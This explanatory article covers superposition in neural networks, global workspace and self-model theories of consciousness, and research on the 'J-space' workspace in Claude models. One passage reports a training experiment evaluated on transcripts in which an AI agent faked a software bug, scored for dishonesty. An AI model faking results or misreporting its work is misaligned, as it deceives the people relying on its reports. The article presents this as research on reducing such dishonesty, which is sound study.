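# Superposition and the search for global workspaces and self-models in neural networks

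## How networks share neurons among features, and what a workspace and a self-model are

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers in each list are the activations of that layer's neurons. To understand how a network arrives at its output, researchers have to find out what these activations represent. Some neurons respond to one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. But in large networks, especially language models, many respond to several unrelated things, which makes their activations harder to interpret. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity.

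The overlap also matters to a debate about consciousness. Global workspace theory explains consciousness by a limited-capacity store whose contents reach many specialized processes at once. Self-model theories explain consciousness, or the part of it that concerns the self, by a system's representation of itself. Researchers have to look for a workspace or a self-model in a network's activations. If unrelated patterns run through the same neurons, researchers could miss one that is present or mistake a mixture of unrelated signals for one.

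### Features, neurons and codes

A feature is a property of the input or of the processing that a network represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, where each neuron is an axis and each state of the layer is a point. The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that gave the subject its present form, considers three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. It uses the third, which it describes as slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, uses a stricter definition. A feature must predict the presence of a concept and also be causally relevant to it, so that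 raising or lowering the feature changes what the model does.

If features are directions, a layer's state is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. A later layer can then read off one feature with a dot product, which measures how far the state extends along that feature's direction. Simple classifiers that use this dot product work well for many concepts, and researchers can often steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. Counterexamples include features that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the linear picture is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

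A distributed code, an old idea in neuroscience, represents each item as a pattern over many neurons. People often treat this as the same thing as superposition, but Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) distinguishes the two with examples from Thorpe (1989). If a layer has to represent every combination of four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a green square by activating two of them. A dense code numbers the sixteen objects in binary and needs only four neurons.

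The compositional code is distributed, because no single neuron represents the green square, but it has no superposition, because it uses eight neurons for eight features. The dense code has maximum superposition, with four neurons representing sixteen unrelated objects. As a result, a weighted sum of the four neurons can't pick out most colours or shapes, and the code becomes ambiguous when two objects appear at once. Olah argues that composition and superposition both draw on a layer's limited supply of distinguishable states. Features that combine freely use up these states with their combinations, so there is room for extra features only where most combinations never occur.

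A weighted sum over the local code's sixteen neurons can detect everything red, even though the code has no separate feature for red. So detecting a property in a network does not show that the network has a feature for it.

Rotation is a more trivial way to distribute a code. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with feature A in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature B in the direction (0.71, −0.71). Each feature involves both neurons, but the two directions are at right angles. When both features are active at strength 1, the layer's state is (1.41, 0), and its dot product with either direction is 1, the correct strength for each feature.

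Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation, while superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. The essay reports that when researchers had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent. A neuron that is hard to describe is not necessarily polysemantic, since it may have no discernible pattern at all. The essay then explains how neurons could be polysemantic in a network without superposition.

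One way is the rotation just described. Most layers apply an activation function to each neuron separately, which gives features some incentive to line up with neurons, but training can still settle on a solution that mixes them. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, random starting weights sometimes assign two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens that assignment. Mixing can even be the right way to compute something. For example, a small network can multiply x and y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Varying one input at a time will reveal neurons that respond to both x and y, though the problem has only two dimensions and their directions don't overlap.

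Features may also not be directions. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, scaling up the activations of one layer can change the label from "cougar" to "fire screen", which should not happen if only the direction of the activations carried meaning. A network could also in principle memorize its data in something like a binary table, with no meaningful features, although the known constructions need weights so extreme that training would probably never produce them. The essay demonstrates none of these mechanisms in a real model, and it holds that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemantic neurons that researchers find. But because these alternatives are possible, a polysemantic neuron alone is not enough evidence that its layer holds more features than dimensions.

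### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained a network small enough to understand completely and showed that superposition can occur in it. The network's input is a list x of n numbers, each standing for one feature. Each feature is absent (has value 0) with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. At S = 0.95, each feature is active in one input out of twenty on average. The network must compress the n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover them.

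The squeezing is a matrix multiplication, h = Wx. Each column W_i of the matrix is the direction that feature i gets in the small space, and h is the sum of the columns of the active features, each times its strength. For the recovery the network uses the same matrix turned on its side, adds a list of constants b (the bias), and applies the ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the others alone:

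x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between the feature directions, so the reading of a single feature i comes out as

x′_i = ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + Σ_(j≠i) (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is the feature's own signal. The second is interference, the false signal that other active features add because their directions overlap with feature i's. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average squared error between x′ and x, with more weight on features that the experimenters designated as more important.

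Without the ReLU, the network gives the m most important features directions at right angles to each other and drops the rest, because representing one more feature always adds at least as much error through interference as it removes. The ReLU changes this by setting negative interference to zero. If only one feature is active and its direction forms an obtuse angle with all the others, all the interference it causes is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the extra feature adds no error on that input.

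For example, the best arrangement of three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane is an equilateral triangle, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. The readings below are for a bias of 0.

| Strengths of the three features | State h | Readings before the ReLU | Output |
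|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The output recovers a single active feature exactly, whatever its strength. Two features at full strength each come out as 0.5, and three at full strength all come out as zero. A weak feature next to a strong one disappears from the output. No method can recover some of the lost information from h alone, because the three directions add up to zero. Raising all three strengths by the same amount therefore leaves h unchanged, so the inputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5) produce the same state.

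Sparsity therefore determines whether superposition helps. If each of the three features is active in 5 per cent of inputs, about 14 per cent of inputs contain at least one of them, and only one in twenty of those contains two or more. The network makes errors on those few inputs but can represent an extra feature. If each feature is active half the time, more than half of the inputs with any active feature contain several, and the errors outweigh the benefit of the extra feature. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the others. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

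Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength gives each neighbour a false reading of about 0.31, which is positive and survives the ReLU. A negative bias pushes this false reading below zero. The bias also lowers the true reading, so the network lengthens the directions slightly to compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, for instance, a fully active feature reads 1 again and its neighbours read 0. The correction is exact only at full strength, and a feature at half strength reads 0.28 instead of 0.5. For features that the network does not represent at all, the bias sets the output to the feature's average value, which is the best guess available.

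In the toy models, features that tend to occur together get directions at right angles where there is room, while features that exclude each other tend to share a dimension in opposite directions. So even a crowded layer can hold a group of related features with little interference among them. The network can also compute with overlapping features, not just store them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to produce the absolute values of 100 features, which takes two neurons per feature if each neuron serves only one feature. Each neuron did serve one feature when the features were dense, but when they were very sparse, all the neurons became highly polysemantic and the network still approximated the absolute values. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

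### How far directions overlap in a large space

Examples in two or three dimensions exaggerate the problem, because directions crowd together quickly there. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions have a dot product of typical size 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them, the dot product is the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, and the square root gives the typical size. For d = 4,096, a plausible width for a language model, the overlap is typically 1/64, or about 0.016.

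Careful arrangement improves on this very little when there are far more directions than dimensions. Welch proved in 1974 that among ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair has an overlap of √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))) or more. For three directions in a plane, this bound is 0.5, the value in the triangle above. As ν grows, the bound approaches 1/√m, the value for random directions. If a small fixed overlap is acceptable, however, the number of directions a network can fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

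The number of features active together limits the network. Their false signals add up like random steps, so in d dimensions, k active features of strength 1 produce noise of about √(k/d) in the reading of any other. In 4,096 dimensions, 16 active features give 0.06 and 300 give 0.27, against a true signal of 1. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) analyzes the toy model when the number of features and the width are both large. In a narrow network, training gives some features a direction and drops the others, even if all are equally frequent. As the width grows, more features get a direction, until at a critical width all of them have one. That width grows as k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features. In the paper's main experiment, with 10,000 features and 50 active on average, the trained networks always represented more features than they had dimensions,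 both below and above the critical width. When features differ in frequency, the more frequent ones take up more of the space.

### The evidence in language models

The experimenters know the toy model's features because they made them. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so superposition is hard to establish there.

The clearest measurements concern a language model's last step, where it compares its internal state with one stored vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined these vectors in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between the vectors fell roughly as 1/m with the width m, as the geometry predicts. The part of the models' error that depends on size fell as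 1/m^0.91, close to the 1/m that the paper's version of the toy model gives for strong superposition.

The conclusion is nearly unavoidable for the output vectors, because vectors for more than fifty thousand tokens cannot all be at right angles to one another in a space of a few thousand dimensions. But Liu and colleagues count each token as one feature and look only at the output matrix, while the features that would matter for a workspace or a self-model lie in earlier layers. Random vectors would also follow the 1/m rule, so it is evidence of crowding but reveals little about how training arranged the vectors. The error exponent supports the account indirectly, because the models' depth grows with their width and also contributes to the error.

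The evidence from the middle layers comes from dictionary learning, a family of methods that look for a large set of directions such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied it to a one-layer transformer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many of the features had a clear meaning and responded to the same thing across languages and even in images. Changing the strength of certain features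 changed the model's output accordingly.

The researchers chose the size of the dictionary, so it does not show how many features the model has. The millions of meaningful directions found in one layer are therefore weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the entries never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. About 12 million did, but no one knows how many of those correspond to units the model uses. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance, so the dictionary leaves a considerable share unexplained. Templeton and colleagues state that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

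Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact, in large language models", because polysemantic neurons have other possible causes and because dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The second reason is more important here, because it means that the method's success does not confirm the assumption that motivated it. Guo and colleagues call superposition a leading account of how models arrange their representations, which is compatible with this conclusion. Superposition does occur in trained toy networks, and the output vectors of language models are certainly crowded. For the middle layers, it is the best available explanation of several findings at once, but nobody has directly counted the features there to compare with the number of dimensions. The model that Templeton and colleagues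 studied is also several generations old.

### The residual stream, the workspace and the self-model

Today's language models are transformers, and most of the discussion of workspaces in them concerns one part of the design, the residual stream. At each token position in the text a transformer keeps one vector, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. A layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a block of ordinary neurons, which transforms the vector at its own position. Since both add their results to the vector, the stream after layer ℓ is simply the initial representation of the token plus the sum of everything that the attention modules and neuron blocks have contributed so far:

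h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_(k≤ℓ) (Attn_k + MLP_k)

Attn_k and MLP_k stand for the outputs of the attention module and the neuron block of layer k. Barez and colleagues describe the stream as a shared communication channel. Its additive form lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions.

No operation in the transformer singles out the individual axes of the stream, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights, and have the same model. The neurons are in the neuron blocks, where the activation function acts on each one separately. Even without superposition, it makes little sense to look at the stream one coordinate at a time, so the search for features there has to be a search for directions.

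The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. It starts from the observation that the brain does many things at once without awareness, such as parsing speech, keeping the body upright and recognizing faces. Specialized processes do this work in parallel, with little access to each other's contents. In the theory, these contents compete for a place in a store of limited capacity, the global workspace. The content that wins is broadcast, meaning that it becomes available to all the processes at once. A driver who hears a siren can slow down, look in the mirror, tell the passenger about it and remember it the next day, because the same content has reached the systems for movement, vision, speech and memory. The theory identifies consciousness with this availability across the system.

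Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later worked out a neural version of the theory, in which neurons with long connections link distant parts of the cortex. In their version, a weak stimulus causes some activity in the sensory areas that then fades, while a slightly stronger one sets off sustained activity across much of the brain. This sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace is called ignition, and it gives the theory a more specific prediction than broadcast alone.

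The residual stream resembles a global workspace in that all later layers can read what one layer writes there. But the theory also says that a workspace has a narrow capacity and that contents compete to enter it, whereas the stream accepts whatever each layer adds. Recent proposals therefore pick out small parts of the stream as candidates for the workspace. One example is the J-space, a set of activations built from a few directions that each dispose the model to say a particular word.

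A self-model is a system's representation of itself or its own processing, which the system uses. Simple examples are the brain's running estimate of where the arms and legs are and a robot's record of its joint angles, which it uses to plan movements. Theories of consciousness that rely on self-models require something richer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that the sense of being someone arises when a system has a model of itself and cannot recognize it as a model. In the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified description of its own attention that helps it control that attention, and people claim to be aware because this description represents them as aware.

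The condition that the system uses the representation matters for language models because a model can produce fluent sentences about itself without representing what is going on inside it. Its training text contains plenty of writing about language models, and it can continue those patterns. Barez and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether models have any special access to their own states. Some models sometimes notice when researchers insert a concept into their activations. But other experiments found that models predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predict that of other models. This suggests that they rely on general knowledge about language models rather than access to their own states. To show that a model has a self-model in the sense of these theories, researchers would have to find the internal representation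 and establish that the model's further processing depends on it.

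## The view that a workspace can be a set of directions across shared neurons

The strongest case that a network can have a workspace despite superposition comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), by Anthropic's interpretability team. The team looked for a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Their candidate is the J-space, which consists of directions in the residual stream. The dimensions that carry the J-space also carry everything else in the stream.

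Global workspace theory describes a workspace by how its contents can be used. A person can report them, call them to mind on purpose, reason with them and apply them to new tasks, while most of the brain's processing goes on without them. None of these properties requires neurons dedicated to workspace contents. The researchers therefore picked out directions by reportability alone, then tested whether activity along those directions had the other properties and whether the rest of the activity in the same layers lacked them.

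### How the J-lens finds a direction for each word

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds for each token in the vocabulary the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final layer's stream at position t and every later position t′. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. For a stream with d dimensions, the Jacobian is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is how much coordinate i of the final state changes per unit change in coordinate j of the earlier state.

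The Jacobian of a single prompt mixes a general tendency with the peculiarities of that prompt. In a question about legs, for instance, a change towards "spider" may raise the score of "eight", while in a story it may raise the score of "web". To isolate the general tendency, the researchers averaged over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the text on which models train:

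J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

The last step multiplies this matrix by the unembedding matrix W_U, whose rows are the output vectors that give each token its score. The product W_U J_ℓ has one row per token, and that row is the token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. To read an activation, the researchers compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, as the model does before its last step, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

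A two-dimensional stream shows why the J_ℓ step is necessary. Suppose the final layer represents "spider" along the first axis, so that its row in W_U is (1, 0), and suppose the layers in between swap the two axes. The J-lens vector for "spider" at the earlier layer is then (0, 1), because the swap turns that direction into (1, 0). The logit lens, an older method, applies W_U directly to the earlier layer, so it would use the wrong axis. In the real model, the two methods agree in the last layers and diverge earlier, where the logit lens often returns fragments. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for that step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens direction.

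The details of the procedure matter little. On Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the next-to-last layer because the last one sometimes added noise to the lists. Averaging over as few as ten prompts gave better readings than the older methods.

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. Up to about layer 38 the lists are mostly noise, and after about layer 92 they show the token the model is about to produce. In between, the words often name something that appears in neither the input nor the next token, such as an unmentioned bug in some code. The researchers call this band the workspace layers. When they gave the model ambiguous inputs, its activations began to settle on one reading at about the depth where the band starts.

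### Why the J-space is not a subspace

A linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin, contains every sum and multiple of its vectors. The workspace cannot be defined as the subspace spanned by the J-lens vectors, because they typically span the whole stream. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the set of J-lens vectors is overcomplete, and any activation can typically be written as a weighted sum of them in many different ways. Defining the J-space therefore requires a further condition.

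The J-space also has a sparsity condition. Only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active at each position, so the researchers define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less.

Suppose the J-lens vectors were the toy model's triangle of directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and k were 1. The J-space would then be three half-lines from the origin, one along each vector. The three vectors span the whole plane, but the J-space would not be a subspace, because adding the first two vectors gives (0.5, 0.87), which lies on none of the half-lines. For larger k, the J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of k vectors. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this union, and the non-J-space part is the remainder. The researchers approximate the nearest point with gradient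 pursuit, an algorithm that picks the vectors one at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a sparse subframe. A frame is a set of vectors that spans a space and may contain more vectors than the space has dimensions. If the superposition hypothesis is correct, the model's features form a frame, and the J-lens vectors are the subset associated with words. But the definition of a sparse subframe fits any collection of vectors, so it does not show that the J-space is a unified whole, and critics deny that it is unified in the way a workspace is.

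Sharing dimensions still adds noise, and a rough calculation gives its size. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions, the J-space part holds a tenth of an activation's variance, and 25 J-lens vectors contribute to it equally and at right angles to one another. If the whole activation has length 1, the J-space part has length 0.32 and each vector contributes 0.06. The rest has length 0.95. If its direction is unrelated to the J-lens vectors, it adds noise of about 0.95/√4,096, or 0.015, along each of them. Each vector's contribution would then be about four times as large as the noise. J-lens vectors for related words overlap more than random directions do, so this ratio is only approximate. Still, a later layer could plausibly read the J-space part reliably even though the rest of the activation holds most of the variance in the same dimensions.

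### Report and deliberate control

In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was near the top of the J-lens list. To test whether the J-space caused the answer, the researchers estimated how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. The model then answered "Rugby".

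This first result provides little evidence about a workspace, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on words. The researchers therefore asked whether other directions that represent the same concept would work equally well. They recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. This gave them a vector for the concept without using the J-lens. They then split the vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

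They repeated the swap with each part separately, scaling both to the same length. Swapping the J-space part put the new item in the model's top five outputs on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 88 per cent for pure J-lens vectors and 5 per cent for the remainder. Because of the scaling, the experiment compares the two parts at equal strength, although the J-space part normally has only about a quarter of the intact vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25).

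The remainder's 5 per cent might have arisen indirectly, if later layers recognized the concept from the remainder and wrote it into the J-space. To rule this out, the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from an undisturbed run at every layer and position. The remainder's effect fell to zero. This control is weaker evidence about report than it seems, however, because near the output a word's J-lens vector is almost the same as the direction that makes the model produce the word. Clamping at every layer therefore nearly prevents the model from giving the answer.

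A second experiment tested whether the model could report a thought it was not about to express. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. While the model read the question, they added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning". In most trials the model named the injected concept only when it reached the relevant point in its answer. At the best strength, the J-space part of a concept vector produced reports nearly as often as a pure J-lens vector. The rest of the concept vector produced few reports even at several times that strength.

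Instructions also affect the J-space. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the J-lens list in the middle of the word "crookedly". Telling the model to ignore a concept left a stronger trace of it in the J-space than not mentioning it. But merely mentioning the concept was almost as effective as telling the model to focus on it, so priming explains much of the apparent control.

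A related experiment separates the J-space from the rest of the activation more clearly. The researchers asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and the J-lens score for "python" rose by several standard deviations. They also used a probe, a direction that distinguishes real Python from other code, with its J-space component removed. The probe's reading stayed near its baseline after the instruction but moved strongly on real Python code. Verb tense, part of speech and capitalization gave similar results. In some of these cases, a real example moved the probe without bringing the property's name into the J-space. A model can thus represent and use a property in other directions while its name is absent from the J-space, and it can load the name without changing the underlying representation.

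### Reasoning with unspoken steps

The method selects J-lens vectors for their link to speech, so their role in silent reasoning is better evidence of a workspace than their role in speech. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the spider, and "spider" appears in the J-lens at intermediate layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" also changed the words before it, from "coming fight" to "morning light".

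Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate produced the answer implied by the new one on 54 per cent of trials in Haiku 4.5 and on 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. That would not happen if they worked by replacing one answer with another, as they might if the "spider" vector contained some "8".

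The researchers then tested again whether the J-space is special. They built a vector for each intermediate from prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it. They split each vector into a J-space part, made up of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The table gives the results of both split experiments.

| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item in the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
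|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part (6–7% of variance for report, about 10–15% for the questions) | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The clamp is more informative for the two-step questions because the clamped concept is not the answer, so holding "spider" fixed does not prevent the model from saying "6". The drop from 28 to 6 per cent therefore suggests that most of the remainder's effect on the answer passes through the J-space. Most of the concept's representation lies outside the J-space, but the next step in the reasoning seems to use the small part inside it.

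A training experiment tests the same link between speech and silent reasoning by changing what the model would say. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks with a request to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They tested it on transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" and "ethical" appeared more often in the J-space. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors of 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22, while removing them from the untrained model left its score unchanged. On a second benchmark, removal undid less of the improvement and also made the untrained model worse. These results suggest that teaching a model what it would say about a situation can change the concepts it uses there,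 even when nobody asks it to reflect.

If the J-space holds contents in a common format, many processes should be able to use the same vector. The researchers tested this with prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. They made the same swap from "France" to "China" in each, and the answers became those for China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

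Results were weaker across the full set of 192 trials, which covered sixteen kinds of question. The swapped-in answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of numbers in none at the normal strength. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the J-lens vectors of their names. Gurnee and colleagues consider both possible and regard the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of the true workspace. The evidence for a common format is therefore good for some kinds of concept and inconclusive for others.

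### What the model can do without the J-space

In global workspace theory, practised skills run without the workspace. To test whether the J-space is similarly selective, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, and swapped, for instance, "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Across eight passages, the J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks. A concept can therefore be present in the J-space while the model performs a task without using it.

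When a model counts characters, the count can be absent from the J-lens until a task calls for it. A model continuing text with lines of fixed width must track the length of each line. Yet in eleven passages, number words almost never appeared in the J-lens, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared and the same change altered the answer, in one case from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the numbers appeared at even more positions, and the answer changed from F to S.

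Another experiment borrows a method from research on conscious control, in which people try to avoid a response they are primed to give. One prompt mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model has to name either the country the text implies or some other country. Removing the "France" vector in the early workspace layers left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Removing the vector in the late layers made "France" less likely in both tasks. The early J-space thus seems to help the model hold back a word, while the late J-space is closer to the intention to say it.

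In the broadest test, the researchers ablated the J-space as a whole. At each token position, across a band of layers, they removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disturb its reasoning and not the answer itself. They ran the ablation at three strengths, which differed in the range of layers covered.

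Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, the model's next-token prediction stayed much the same at most positions. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. On summarization, translation, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on maths problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The researchers interpret this as the model storing intermediate results in its written text instead of in the J-space.

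The split between spared and impaired tasks does not simply follow difficulty or the need for reasoning. Open-ended trivia questions need little reasoning, yet performance on them suffered. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict whether a given task will need the J-space, and they suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that does not depend on the J-space. That would make the selectivity result true by definition. The evidence is better where the distinction between automatic and other processing exists before the test, as with continuing a Spanish passage and naming its language.

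### How much the J-space holds

To measure the capacity of the J-space, the researchers rebuilt activations by adding J-lens vectors one at a time, and counted how many they could add before another vector improved the match no more than another random direction did. The median in the workspace layers was about 25 vectors, whereas psychologists usually estimate that people can hold three or four items in working memory. Together, the vectors accounted for less than 10 per cent of the activation's variance beyond what random directions could explain.

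Twenty-five vectors do not necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. After the model read the single word "shark" in a list, its J-lens readings included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which list words ranked among the top 25 J-lens readings at any workspace layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet, so the J-space seems to have represented the category through its members. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any time, however long the list became. At any single layer, only one or two were present. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

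Contents can also compete. When the researchers asked the model to think about two concepts while it copied a sentence, both often appeared at the same token, about as often as chance would predict. A concept and an arithmetic problem appeared together less often. At tokens where one appeared in the J-lens, the other appeared in 9 per cent of cases, against 29 per cent in the control. The answer to the arithmetic problem reached the top five J-lens readings somewhere in the response in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent without the second task. The J-space therefore has a limited capacity, but the limit depends on what it holds, and different layers can hold different things at once.

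### Broadcast without special neurons

A transformer can broadcast information from layer to layer at one token position and, through attention, to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues examined the weights for both paths.

To measure how strongly the layers amplify J-lens vectors, the researchers fed a J-lens vector of length 1 alone into the next layer's neuron block (MLP) and measured the size of the output. They divided this by the median size for random directions to get the gain, so a gain of 1 means the output was as large as for a typical random direction. In the workspace layers, the gain for J-lens vectors rose to about 10. It stayed near 1 for the directions into which single neurons write their output. The researchers call the measure approximate because in normal use the block receives many features at once and responds to their combination.

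They also used directions from a sparse autoencoder to study individual neurons, sorting the features into six equal groups by how closely each matched a few J-lens vectors. By chance, about a sixth of neurons would have their strongest input connection in each group. In the early workspace layers, up to 42 per cent had it in the group closest to the J-space and 6 per cent in the group farthest from it. Many ordinary neurons are therefore disproportionately sensitive to the J-space, which has no separate population of neurons. Anthropic reports that in some parts of the network J-space patterns have about a hundred times as much connection to other components as ordinary patterns.

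Part of this was expected, because the J-lens looks for directions in which a small change has a consistent effect on the output, and amplification by later layers is one way to produce such an effect. So although the weights support the idea of broadcast, this evidence is not independent of how the researchers chose the vectors.

The test for the path across token positions includes a stronger control. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and the researchers looked for heads that amplify J-lens vectors and copy them faithfully, so that "France" arrives as "France" and not as "Spain". They ranked the heads on both measures and took the top 1 per cent in the workspace layers. For comparison, they did the same with several other sets of directions, including the J-lens vectors after a random rotation. The rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles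 between them, and therefore their overlaps, but it changes how they lie relative to the model's weights. The heads found for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those found for the rotated vectors. The weights must therefore fit these particular directions, because the geometry of the set alone can't explain the result.

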